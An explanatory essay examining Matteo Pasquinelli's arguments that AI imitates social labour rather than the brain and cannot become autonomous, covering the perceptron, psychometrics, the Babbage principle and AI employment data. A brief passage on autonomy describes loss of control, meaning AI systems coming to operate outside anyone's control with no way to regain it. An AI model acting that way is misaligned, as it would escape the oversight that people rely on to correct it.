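# Matteo Pasquinelli's critique of AI as an artificial brain and an autonomous intelligence

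## The ideas Pasquinelli opposes and his first arguments against them, 2016–2021

Matteo Pasquinelli is an Italian philosopher of science who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) imitates how people organise labour and social life, not how a brain works, and that it cannot become autonomous from society. He is an associate professor at Ca' Foscari University of Venice. His book *The Eye of the Master* won the 2024 Deutscher Memorial Prize, an award for writing in the Marxist tradition, according to the *Biography* on his website. He was previously professor of media philosophy at the University of Arts and Design in Karlsruhe (HfG Karlsruhe), from 2017 to 2023 according to HfG Karlsruhe's *Matteo Pasquinelli*. He now runs AIMODELS, a five-year research project that aims to write the history of AI as a history of how people have defined and measured intelligence. Ca' Foscari University's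 *AI MODELS* sets the project against "myths of 'superintelligence'", and HfG Karlsruhe's *ERC Consolidator Grant* puts its European funding at about 2 million euros.

Pasquinelli's politics come from *operaismo*, or workerism, a current of Italian Marxism that began in the 1960s and treats workers' knowledge and resistance, more than machines or markets, as the force that reshapes industry. In *Italian Operaismo and the Information Machine*, Pasquinelli (2014) revisited a 1963 workerist study of cybernetics and concluded that factory workers were already information workers. Workerism had also long opposed what the political theorist Langdon Winner called "autonomous technology". *Autonomist Marxism and the Information Society* uses that phrase for the view that inventions are the prime movers and that the economy, culture and politics follow. This opposition is usually part of the background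 when Pasquinelli denies that AI is autonomous.

### Three claims, and two meanings of "autonomous"

Pasquinelli opposes three claims: that AI copies the brain, that it is on its way to general intelligence, and that it may become an autonomous agent. In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli (2023) describes the dominant view as a quest "to solve intelligence" by finding its secret in the logic of the mind or the physiology of the brain. He calls the idea that AI may one day become autonomous "pure fantasy". Rejecting one of these claims doesn't require rejecting the others, though, since someone can think that today's programs work nothing like a brain and still expect them to outdo people at nearly everything.

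Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, though definitions vary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition mentions brains or consciousness, and OpenAI's is based on labour, which is close to Pasquinelli's own approach. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

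The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human intelligence falls far behind. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes the classic argument, which the British mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Pasquinelli instead describes the Singularity as the moment when computers become self-conscious, which Good's argument does not require.

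The word "autonomous" causes the most confusion, because the two sides often use it in different senses. Operational autonomy is a system's ability to carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. Independence from society is its ability to exist and improve without human labour, data and institutions. OpenAI's charter refers to operational autonomy, as do Bengio and colleagues when they define an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight. Pasquinelli nearly always means independence from society.

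A system can have a lot of operational autonomy without being independent. An agent that works unattended for a day still runs in a data centre that people built, power and repair. Dependence doesn't make a system controllable, either. A computer worm can't survive without other people's computers, and it is hard to get rid of because it lives on them. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That definition doesn't require the systems to manage without human society.

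### Animism, the Turing test and the autonomy of capital

*Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning* (Pasquinelli, 2016) begins with animism, the belief that nonhuman things have minds or souls. Pasquinelli argues that people who believe machines think are doing what less industrialised cultures have long done, and he calls AI "animism for the rich". He explains this habit by saying that in hostile surroundings it is useful to suspect that a strange object is alive and dangerous. People once directed that suspicion at the night and now direct it at data centres and machine learning.

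He then draws on psychology, where "Theory of Mind" means the ability to suppose that others have thoughts and intentions of their own. Infants acquire it when they find out that their mother does not always want what they want, and adults use it to play poker. People can also apply it too widely, as conspiracy theorists do when they explain a catastrophe by inventing an evil mind behind it. Pasquinelli considers the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, another example. In his account, Californian engineers project a mind onto their supercomputers and then fear its awakening. He thinks such projection usually lets people avoid facing a political problem.

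Pasquinelli uses Elon Musk as his example of an entrepreneur who warns about machine intelligence. In a footnote he suggests that Musk's concerns "probably originate" from the unfair practices of Google, Musk's largest corporate competitor. The suspicion isn't absurd, since Musk co-founded OpenAI (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018) and so had a stake in who led the field.

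The argument then turns to Alan Turing's test of 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and if the judge can't tell which is which, Turing saw no ground for denying that the machine thinks. Pasquinelli objects that this measures command of social convention. A machine that passes has shown good manners and familiarity with human habits, and the test simply takes for granted that a Theory of Mind can carry over to computation. He compares it with Hegel's story of the master and the slave, in which self-consciousness also depends on recognition by someone else. In Hegel the power relation is in plain view, and in Turing's game it has vanished. (He likes Turing's 1948 paper better, because the machine there learns through outside interference and makes mistakes, as a child does.)

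The media scholar Simone Natale also reads the Turing test as being about a relation between people and machines. According to *The AI of the Beholder*, a discussion of Natale's work, Natale credits Turing with seeing this in 1950. Pasquinelli reads Turing as having left out the politics of that relation.

Pasquinelli's central step in the essay is to argue that if the machine imitates conventions, it imitates society rather than any individual. He coins the word "sociomorphic" for machine intelligence because it takes the form of social relations, whereas a biomorphic machine would take the form of a living thing. As evidence, he points to the algorithms of 2016, which searched vast stores of social data for correlations, norms and trends. Uber and Airbnb used such data to calculate prices centrally, which the economist Friedrich Hayek had thought only the scattered signals of a market could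 do.

Pasquinelli argues that the mirror also distorts, because machines amplify the divisions they take in. He sees this in the class and racial bias that even the New York Police Department acknowledged in its crime-predicting algorithms at a conference that year, and in a Microsoft chatbot that had ended up posting fascist rants on Twitter.

Pasquinelli does not deny that machines have intelligence. He reserves "artificial intelligence" for models in the image of a person or an organism, and uses "machine intelligence" for a kind that does not resemble living things. He hopes that machine intelligence could make collective knowledge visible and serve social justice. He urges the AGI community to work on a collective intelligence instead of building "the One Mind", and complains that the community "astonishingly lacks" the political basics of, for example, the free software movement.

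That complaint is now out of date, at least as a complaint about silence on politics. OpenAI promised in its charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) puts resistance to concentrated power first on OpenAI's list and wants key decisions to go through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". Pasquinelli could fairly answer that the head of a very powerful company wrote this, and that in the same document Altman defends buying huge amounts of computing power and bringing more of the supply chain in-house. But he would then be disputing whose politics are adequate, rather than claiming that OpenAI has none.

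The essay's conclusion explains its title. Encephalization is a term from evolutionary biology for the growth of brains, and Pasquinelli applies it to capital, which gathers human intelligence first into the factory and then into the data centre. He draws on the historian Simon Schaffer, who wrote about Charles Babbage's calculating engines and observed that machines could look intelligent only once the workforce around them had become invisible. Pasquinelli concludes that believing in the autonomy of AI means supporting "the autonomy of capital against the autonomy of society". He inherits this contrast from workerism. Michael Hardt's account of Italian radical theory, in e-flux (2013), describes a movement that insisted on the autonomy of the social against the State and capital. Pasquinelli's practical point seems to be that people who believe the machine is in charge stop asking about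 its owners.

### What is left after the diagnosis

Much of this explains why people hold a belief without showing that the belief is false. In Pasquinelli's own examples, the infant who attributes a mind to its mother is right, and the poker player who suspects a bluff often is too. He concedes that suspicion of strange objects is useful, which it could hardly be if the objects were never dangerous. The same applies to Musk's case, since a product may be unsafe even if a rival warns about it purely out of self-interest.

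The diagnosis fits some people. Pasquinelli quotes David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, two researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, who report that many expect the internet to "awaken" as a conscious being. But the diagnosis fits Good poorly, and it does not apply to the definitions of AGI, agents and loss of control in Bengio and colleagues, because none of those definitions requires a machine to become conscious.

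Besides discussing motives, the essay argues by analogy that machine intelligence need not follow a biological ancestor, since engineers did not design the aeroplane to fly as birds do. This is a decent argument against the claim that AI must copy the brain, but not against the other two claims, because aeroplanes do fly, and faster than birds. The essay also opposes the view, which Pasquinelli finds in Stephen Wolfram and Ray Kurzweil, that everything in nature computes. He replies that computation is an economic process that extracts valuable information and discards the rest, and that atoms do not do this. He may be right, but a person can expect AGI without believing that anything other than computers computes.

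The remaining argument bears directly on autonomy. Pasquinelli writes that machine intelligence "will never be autonomous from humankind", since it is a functional component of industrial planning, marketing, security and finance. That premise was true in 2016, but it describes only the jobs that machines had then. To justify "never", he would also need to explain why a system that began as a component could not later manage without the rest, or act against it. Components do act against the whole, as when a trading program bankrupts its owner while still being a functional component of finance. The argument is plausible but incomplete as a claim about independence from society, and it does very little to rule out operational autonomy.

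Pasquinelli's positive thesis is more promising. He claims that what looks like the machine's own intelligence comes from social data, though in 2016 he mostly asserted this and gave some examples.

### The Nooscope: machine learning as a lens

In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) describe a mechanism for the thesis. Vladan Joler works on new media at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia. The paper accompanies a large diagram of how machine learning works and fails, and a slightly revised version appeared in the journal *Interface Critique* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2021). Pasquinelli and Joler set out to challenge AI both as a technical definition of intelligence and as a political form "autonomous from society and the human".

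Against the first target, Pasquinelli and Joler propose that machine learning is an instrument. The word "Nooscope" comes from the Greek for knowledge and for looking, and the idea follows Leibniz, who compared his planned calculus of reasoning to the microscope and the telescope. A telescope lets astronomers see further without itself seeing anything. Pasquinelli and Joler argue that machine learning likewise lets people find patterns in more data than they could ever read. The training data are the object under observation, the learning algorithm is the instrument, and the statistical model is the resulting image. During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters in small steps until the model fits the data. The model misses the pattern if the fit is too loose and recognises only the data it was trained on if the fit is too close.

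The lens loses information when it compresses data. Pasquinelli and Joler give the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million labelled pictures that takes up about 150 gigabytes. Inception v3, a Google program trained on it, labels pictures correctly 78% of the time and takes up 92 megabytes, a reduction of roughly 1,600 to one. The compression ratio is a loose measure of distortion, since a program that sorts pictures doesn't need to store them, and they say only that it "partially" describes the loss.

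Some distortion already exists in society. People add more when they choose and label the data, and the algorithm then exaggerates both. Pasquinelli and Joler recount that online workers labelled hundreds of pictures a minute for ImageNet, at a few cents per task, using a ready-made list of categories. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen later found that one category for photographs of people was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". DeepDream, Google's experiment in running such a network backwards to generate pictures, produced dumbbells with a human arm attached because the network had learnt them that way.

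Pasquinelli and Joler derive a limit from the same mechanism, "the undetection of the new". A model can't recognise what has no precedent in its data, such as a fresh metaphor or an odd obstacle on the road, and when it generates, it can only improvise within the styles it was trained on. This part of the paper has aged worst. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. They also describe a training method that rewards a model when its answer is verified as correct, which is possible for a mathematical proof, so the model is no longer only fitting a record of what people have done. The optical analogy also fits agents poorly, because they can take actions on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, which has no equivalent in a telescope.

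Against the idea that AI is an autonomous intelligence, Pasquinelli and Joler start from the word "artificial", which they think suggests alien minds reproducing themselves in silicon. They argue that talk of alien minds hides two real developments, the growing geopolitical autonomy of technology companies and the disappearance of workers' autonomy from view. They accept that nobody can retrace the reasoning of a deep neural network, but they deny that this makes it an occult power beyond study or political control. They compare it to the steam engine, which worked before anyone had the thermodynamics to explain it. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because early boilers often exploded.

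Pasquinelli and Joler's best evidence is the human labour that AI depends on. People compose the datasets, supervise the algorithms and evaluate the models, and workers in Venezuela, Brazil and Italy train the vision systems of German self-driving cars. They write that the human worker "has never left the loop". The data also record human skills, such as the watching that drivers and guards do all day, so Pasquinelli and Joler trace machine intelligence back to the division of labour.

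This argument is stronger than the "functional component" argument of 2016, because readers can check whether the machines still depend on the things it lists. They may come to depend less on human research, which is one item on the list. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) forecasts that AI doing AI research will become the determining factor in the pace of progress within a few years, but even then people would still have to build the data centres.

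## The 2023 book on neural networks, the brain and general intelligence

*The Eye of the Master* adds a history to the claim that machine intelligence comes from society. Much of that history concerns artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights between simple connected units. Pasquinelli denies in the introduction that the "inner code" of AI imitates biological intelligence, although the name "neural network" suggests that engineers copied the brain. His main example is the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in the 1950s. The choice is bold because Rosenblatt himself called the perceptron a brain model.

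### The perceptron and the space of 400 dimensions

Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with money from the US Navy, which wanted machines that could recognise ships and other targets. In 1957 he simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer, and after fifty trials it could distinguish punched cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the Navy expected the invention to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

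The purpose-built version, the Mark I of 1960, could recognise simple letters, but only if they were in the middle of its field of view. Its input came from a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Fixed connections ran from the sensors to 512 "association units", and adjustable connections ran from those to eight output units. Each unit added up its inputs and switched on if the total passed a threshold.

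Pasquinelli explains the mathematics using the Mark I's picture size of 400 pixels. Listing the brightness of each pixel in a fixed order turns a picture into 400 numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, so 400 numbers fix a point in a space of 400 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distances in it work as usual, and similar pictures lie close together. To recognise a letter, the machine needs a boundary that separates pictures of that letter from all others. The perceptron's boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line on a map. In an interview with Anderson (2024) in *What is AI?*, Pasquinelli adds that later systems place words and sounds in such spaces too.

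By Pasquinelli's own figures, the Mark I had 512 × 8 = 4,096 adjustable weights, so each output unit had 512, not the 400 he gives elsewhere in the chapter. Its flat boundary therefore lay in the space of the association units' activity, not that of the pixels. This does not weaken his argument, since the geometry is the same.

### A perceptron worked by hand

Take an eye with only two pixels. The picture (1,0) has the left pixel lit and (0,1) has the right pixel lit, which makes this a miniature of the punched-card test. The perceptron should answer 1 for left and 0 for right. It has one weight for each pixel, w = (w₁, w₂), and a constant b. For a picture x it calculates

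w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and answers 1 if the result is above zero, and 0 otherwise. After an error it adds (target − answer)·x to w and (target − answer) to b. After a correct answer the difference is zero, so nothing changes. Start with all the numbers at zero:

| Picture x | Target | w and b before | w·x + b | Answer | Target − answer | w and b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | (0,0), 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1,0), 1 |
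| (0,1) | 0 | (1,0), 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | (1,−1), 0 |

The perceptron now calculates x₁ − x₂. This gives 1 for the left picture and −1 for the right, so the perceptron classifies both correctly after one pass. Its boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, which also sorts pictures that were not in the training set. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.3, the result is 0.6 and the answer is 1.

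This perceptron can never learn some simple tasks. Suppose it should answer 1 only when exactly one pixel is lit. The blank picture must get 0, so b ≤ 0. Each picture with one lit pixel must get 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The picture with both pixels lit must get 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. The last two inequalities together require b > 0, which contradicts b ≤ 0. The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published limits of this kind in 1969, and neural networks then received little funding for years. Networks with more layers don't have this problem, because their boundaries can bend. Rosenblatt had already proposed such networks but had no efficient way to train them.

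Some of this comes from the study of neurons. The sum and the threshold are a simplified model of a nerve cell, which fires if the impulses reaching it add up to enough. The idea that learning means changing the strength of connections comes mostly from the psychologist Donald Hebb. The rest is geometry and statistics, and someone who had never heard of neurons could fully understand the table above.

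The early learning rules were more biological than the one in the table. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, mostly analysed versions in which active cells gained strength, in one case at the expense of inactive ones, as if they were competing for nutrients. The error-correction rule came later, and it is the part of the perceptron that has lasted best and least resembles a cell. So Pasquinelli has a point about the move away from biology.

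### Psychometrics and the general factor

Pasquinelli claims that the statistics came from psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities, as in IQ tests. He relies here on research by Jonathan Penn, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the early history of AI. In 1953 Rosenblatt, then a doctoral student at Cornell, gave some two hundred students a questionnaire of six hundred items about their childhood, with answers on a numerical scale, and looked for clusters of similar personalities. He also built a machine for this work, which took two seconds to do a calculation that took a desk computer 15 minutes. A completed questionnaire is a long list of numbers, like a digital picture. Pasquinelli thinks that Rosenblatt noticed this likeness "probably towards the end of his PhD" and adapted his tool for comparing people so that it could compare pictures.

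The "probably" is needed here because Pasquinelli quotes no letter or paper in which Rosenblatt makes the connection, though Penn's evidence shows that Rosenblatt knew these methods well just before he invented the perceptron. Rosenblatt's 1958 paper cites none of the founders of psychometrics among its 18 references, but this is weak evidence against the claim, because scientists often don't cite tools they use every day. A stronger objection is that when Rosenblatt once named a field with mathematics related to his own, at a symposium near London in 1958, he named particle physics. Even so, he automated the comparison of personality profiles and, within a few years, the comparison of pictures, so he quite likely carried something over from the first project to the second.

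Psychometrics has its own theory of general intelligence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even unrelated ones. Each child can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the test scores. If the scores rise and fall together, the points form a long, thin cloud. Spearman's general factor, or g, is roughly the long axis of that cloud, and a child's position along it represents their general intelligence. The axis summarises the scores, but it doesn't show that any single thing in the head produces them. Louis Thurstone, a later psychologist, preferred to divide intelligence into as many as seven separate abilities.

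Pasquinelli argues that AI automates a measure that psychologists built to rank people. Francis Galton founded psychometrics hoping to prove a link between intelligence and ethnicity, and IQ tests were later used to support racial segregation and discipline workers. *The Automation of General Intelligence* (Pasquinelli, 2023), the book's conclusion, argues that machine learning automates the statistics once used to measure people's abilities. It adds that machine learning strengthens the old hierarchies, because every comparison of people with machines implies a judgement about which workers are replaceable. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025), his Deutscher lecture, treats the IQ test and AI as one development, in which the test supplies the social measure and AI automates it.

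This claim goes further than the history supports. Spearman's method finds the few axes along which people differ most, without using labelled examples, while the perceptron uses labelled examples to find a boundary between categories. Both represent things as lists of numbers, but so do physics and map-making, and a perceptron that sorts triangles from squares does not rank people. The charge fits better where an employer or a police force uses a model to score people, and there the history of IQ testing is a useful warning. Pasquinelli weakens the charge by extending it too far, as when he tells Anderson that "any form of knowledge reduction is racist". If he means that literally, it applies even to harmless simplifications such as bus timetables.

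### Hayek as a forerunner

Pasquinelli also names the economist Friedrich Hayek as an unexpected ancestor of neural networks. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek described the mind as a classifier that groups events by their effect in the nervous system, whether or not they are physically alike. He imagined a simplified telephone exchange in which several wires ring the same bell, so that all signals on those wires count as one kind of event. The perceptron's output units work much like those bells. Hayek's theory is an early form of connectionism, the view that thinking arises from many simple connected units rather than rules for handling symbols.

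Pasquinelli connects this with Hayek's economics. In 1945 Hayek compared prices to a telecommunications system that lets people act sensibly while knowing very little. In a neural network, too, no single unit contains the picture of an apple, and recognition depends on all the units together. *How to Make a Class* (Pasquinelli, 2021) argues that Hayek used his theory of the mind to support an ideological view of the market. If so, one of the founding theories of neural networks included a theory of society.

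Rosenblatt's 1958 paper names Hebb and Hayek as the most suggestive sources for his theory. But it cites *The Sensory Order* and none of Hayek's economics, and it lists Hayek among theorists "more directly concerned with the biological nervous system". The Hayek connection therefore brings biology into the perceptron at least as much as the market, which is an odd result for a book meant to keep biology out.

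There is also some doubt whether Hayek was a connectionist. Rust (2011), in *Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism*, grants that much in Hayek's book supports the idea but finds an important difference between his theory and connectionism. The blog Man Without Qualities (2012) quotes Rust's view that Hayek and the philosophical connectionists were asking different questions. This matters less for Pasquinelli's history, since Rosenblatt could borrow Hayek's mechanism without asking the same question.

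### How much came from the brain

The full title of Rosenblatt's paper, "The Perceptron: A Probabilistic Model for Information Storage and Organization in the Brain", gives some support to both sides. Rosenblatt opens by asking how higher organisms perceive, remember and think. He then claims to predict learning curves from physical quantities, such as the number of connections to each cell and the threshold at which it fires. He chose one pattern of connections partly because physiological evidence seemed to support it. In a 1961 passage that Pasquinelli quotes, Rosenblatt called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and denied that he had invented it to recognise patterns.

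Rosenblatt didn't think he was making a replica, though. He called perceptrons extreme simplifications that exaggerate some features of the nervous system and suppress others. In *Perceptron*, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) quote his 1960 remark that he was studying networks "which include biological nervous systems as a subclass". He seems to have been looking for laws that apply to both brains and machines, an aim that takes the brain into account without copying it.

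Later vision networks drew more specifically on brain research. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published a study of single cells in the cat's visual cortex. Each cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, and convolutional networks similarly apply small filters to a picture one patch at a time. Pasquinelli writes in a single sentence that the cat study inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's "neocognitron" of 1980, then Yann LeCun's network of 1989, and finally AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the deep learning boom. That sentence is hard to reconcile with his introduction.

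Pasquinelli words the claim more carefully elsewhere. In the conclusion he writes that Rosenblatt was "not only inspired by theories of neuroplasticity", the brain's ability to rewire itself, but also by statistical tools from psychology. In the 2025 lecture he writes that Rosenblatt developed the perceptron "not simply by imitating" biological networks. Between the two, in the interview with Anderson, he said that AI "has nothing to do with human intelligence". The evidence supports the two careful statements well, but his bolder conclusions depend on the stronger one from the interview.

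The strong version nearly works if the "inner code" is read charitably, as what a trained network contains rather than its layout. Nothing in the perceptron's circuits makes an output mean "ship", because people decide that when they label the examples. On this reading, society supplied the network's content, although biology helped to design its layout.

This history doesn't settle whether trained networks work like brains, because two systems can arrive at the same solution independently, as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. The only way to find out is to compare networks with brains, and Pasquinelli offers one relevant finding. Image networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50 rely more on texture than shape, so they may tell an elephant from a cat by its skin. The finding concerns only a few networks of the 2010s, but it is better evidence of a difference from human vision than the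 history of Rosenblatt's student years.

### Whether origins limit abilities

Even if Pasquinelli is right about psychometrics and Hayek, it doesn't follow that AI is incapable of anything in particular. Probability theory grew out of questions about gambling, and insurers and physicists now use it without trouble. Pasquinelli takes the adoption of statistical tools as proof that the "master algorithm" of artificial general intelligence is "a statistical illusion projected by data". That conclusion requires a further premise, that statistical methods can't produce general ability, and he can't establish it from the history of those methods.

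Rosenblatt tried to set such a limit based on what the perceptron could do rather than on its origins. He judged that it could learn to name the colour of an object on the left but would struggle with "Name the object left of the square", because that requires recognising a relation between two objects. His conclusion that higher abstraction needed some system "more advanced in principle" was sound for his machine.

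An origin does matter if it still has an effect. A model trained on prejudiced labels will reproduce the prejudice because of those labels, whatever Galton believed.

Pasquinelli also argues, without relying on history, that human intelligence has no inner logic for a machine to discover, because intelligence is social and depends on its setting. He cites the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky in support. In an admiring review, *Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master*, Levant asks whether human intelligence might then also come from absorbing social practices. The question works as an objection, though Levant doesn't offer it as one. If people become intelligent by absorbing the conventions around them, we can hardly deny that a machine is intelligent because it has absorbed them too. Pasquinelli could answer that children take part in social life and can change its conventions, while a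 model has only the record. That difference may well be important, but it concerns what children and models do now, so researchers can test how much it matters.

### A definition of AGI from psychometrics

Two years after the book came out, a paper by well-known AI researchers supported Pasquinelli's link between AI and psychometrics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it adapts tests of human abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. One co-author works at the Institute for Applied Psychometrics. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains, the theory puts the general factor g at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens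 of narrow ones at the bottom. This connects the definition directly with Spearman, who proposed g.

The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

Pasquinelli can fairly say that these researchers took the standard for general intelligence from the tradition he had pointed to. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and that equal weights are only one of many possible weightings. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that validating a test on people can't show that the adapted version measures the same property in a machine. GPT-5's profile illustrates the problem, since the same scores in an adult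 would call for a neurological examination. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses the 2025 scores and reduces the ten abilities further, to two dimensions.

The definition is a way of grading a machine, though, and does not show that AI is automated psychometrics. It would work equally well on a machine copied cell by cell from a brain. The total score is not a version of g either, because Spearman calculated g from correlations between tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten numbers. They warn against relying on the sum, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

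Their results are also evidence against inferring AI's limits from its origins. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten on solving unfamiliar problems on the spot, and GPT-5 scored seven. Both models descend from the perceptron, so their shared origin wasn't what held GPT-4 back.

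## The labour theory of automation and the dispute over it, 2023–2025

In *The Eye of the Master*, psychometrics is one part of what Pasquinelli calls the labour theory of automation, the view that machines take their design from the way people have already divided their work. Pasquinelli and Caffoni argue in *Models of Hand and Head* (2024) that people cooperate first and machines automate their cooperation later. *The Eye of the Master* starts with a truck driver, Pasquinelli's father. Pasquinelli counts driving as intellectual work, and the trouble engineers have had automating it supports this view.

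### From the workshop to the Difference Engine

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith traced the invention of labour-saving machines to the division of labour. A worker who only cuts the wire for pins repeats one movement all day, and it is much easier to build a machine for that movement than for the whole trade of pin-making.

In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony applied Smith's idea to arithmetic. He had to produce huge tables of logarithms, so a few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group prepared the starting values, and a much larger group only added and subtracted. The method of differences made this possible. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and they always grow by 2. The next gap is therefore 11, and adding it to 25 gives the next square, 36, without any multiplication. The gaps between logarithms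 are less regular, but the same method gives close enough values over a short stretch of the table.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage then designed the Difference Engine, which used gear wheels to do the additions. In a manual of 1832, he explained the general principle that once each step of a job needs only a simple tool, joining the tools and driving them from one source of power makes a machine. Pasquinelli concludes that computation began "as the automation of the division of mental labour". The engine automated only the lowest grade of that labour, and mathematicians were still needed to choose the formulas.

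Karl Marx adopted much of this but began with the workers, whose cooperation he thought gave machines their form. Babbage had written from the supervisor's view of the workshop, the "eye of the master". In Marx's account, social relations such as the wage system and the division of labour drive the development of tools and engines, rather than the reverse. Conflict motivates much of this development, and Marx thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 to serve as weapons against workers' revolts.

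The labour theory of automation works well for looms and calculating engines but badly for the transistor, which every large AI model needs to run. Physicists at Bell Labs developed the transistor from semiconductor research, and no workers had previously amplified telephone signals by hand.

### The Babbage principle in numbers

Babbage also noticed that dividing a job into tasks lets an employer buy only the exact amount of each skill that the job needs. This is the Babbage principle. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a skilled worker at 20 an hour and eight need only someone at 5 an hour. If the skilled worker does everything, the employer pays

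10 × 20 = 200.

If the employer divides the job, the cost is

2 × 20 + 8 × 5 = 80.

The employer saves 120 although nobody works any faster. To do this, the employer must first find out which tasks need which skill, then time and price each one, which is why Pasquinelli says that dividing labour also measures it. It ranks the workers too, since an hour of one person's work now counts for four hours of another's. The ranking depends partly on bargaining power, and Pasquinelli stresses that such measures result from long political negotiations. If the low-paid workers organised and got 10 an hour, the divided job would cost 120.

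On the same figures, a machine that did the eight simple hours would save 160 if the skilled worker had been doing them, but only 40 once the employer has divided the job. So dividing work makes a machine easier to design but less profitable to install. If the low wage rises to 10, the machine saves 80. That agrees with Pasquinelli's remark that employers automate where labour is expensive and resists, but it also means the division of labour alone can't explain when automation happens.

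### Large models as the "automation of automation"

Somebody had to study weaving before building a power loom. Machine learning requires much less of this preparation, because an algorithm can learn from examples to imitate work such as translation, driving or captioning pictures. Pasquinelli calls machine learning the "automation of automation" because it automates part of the machine designer's job. He thinks large models have come closest so far to mechanising the general intellect, Marx's term for a society's shared knowledge as it comes to be embodied in machines.

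The phrase describes large models well, but it poses a problem for the labour theory. According to Pasquinelli, the theory rests on the old principle that labour has to become "mechanical" on its own before machinery replaces it. The work of de Prony's assistants had become mechanical in this way, but models also learnt a good deal from the finished work of novelists and mathematicians, which nobody had first broken down into routine steps. If an algorithm can take over such work, labour no longer has to be divided before it can be automated.

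In his Deutscher lecture, Pasquinelli avoids this problem by broadening the term so that all knowledge becomes "a division of labour at large, a configuration of relations". This definition is broad enough to include a crossword. With a definition that broad, the theory can't be wrong about any machine and explains little about any of them.

### Managers, new jobs and the employment figures

Pasquinelli argues that algorithms replace managers before they replace workers. On a platform such as Uber, software assigns jobs and tracks drivers, as a foreman once did, while the platform takes on more drivers. He therefore thinks the fear that AI will fully replace jobs is misguided. He argues that AI displaces workers into a new order, often with more precarious jobs.

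The lecture adds a mechanism, based on Marx's formula for the rate of profit:

p = s / (c + v)

Here v is wages, c is machinery and materials, and s is surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond their wages. If c is 60, v is 40 and s is 40, the rate is 40%. If AI then replaces half the workers, and c rises to 80 while v and s fall to 20 each, the rate drops to 20%. If new jobs bring v and s back to 40 each, it recovers to 33%. Pasquinelli reads the formula as describing such cycles, in which AI replaces workers in the short run and moves them to new jobs in the long run. But the calculation assumes the new jobs, and nothing in the formula implies that they will appear.

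The better reason is that earlier machines left people new things to do. They did so because each could do only a narrow range of tasks, as a loom only weaves. A machine that automates automation, in Pasquinelli's own phrase, might learn the new tasks as well, so his phrase is a reason to doubt that AI will follow the old pattern.

So far, employment figures support him on the absence of mass job losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. They did find that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed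 ones, according to their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It was 15% in the data up to July 2025 and has kept widening since.

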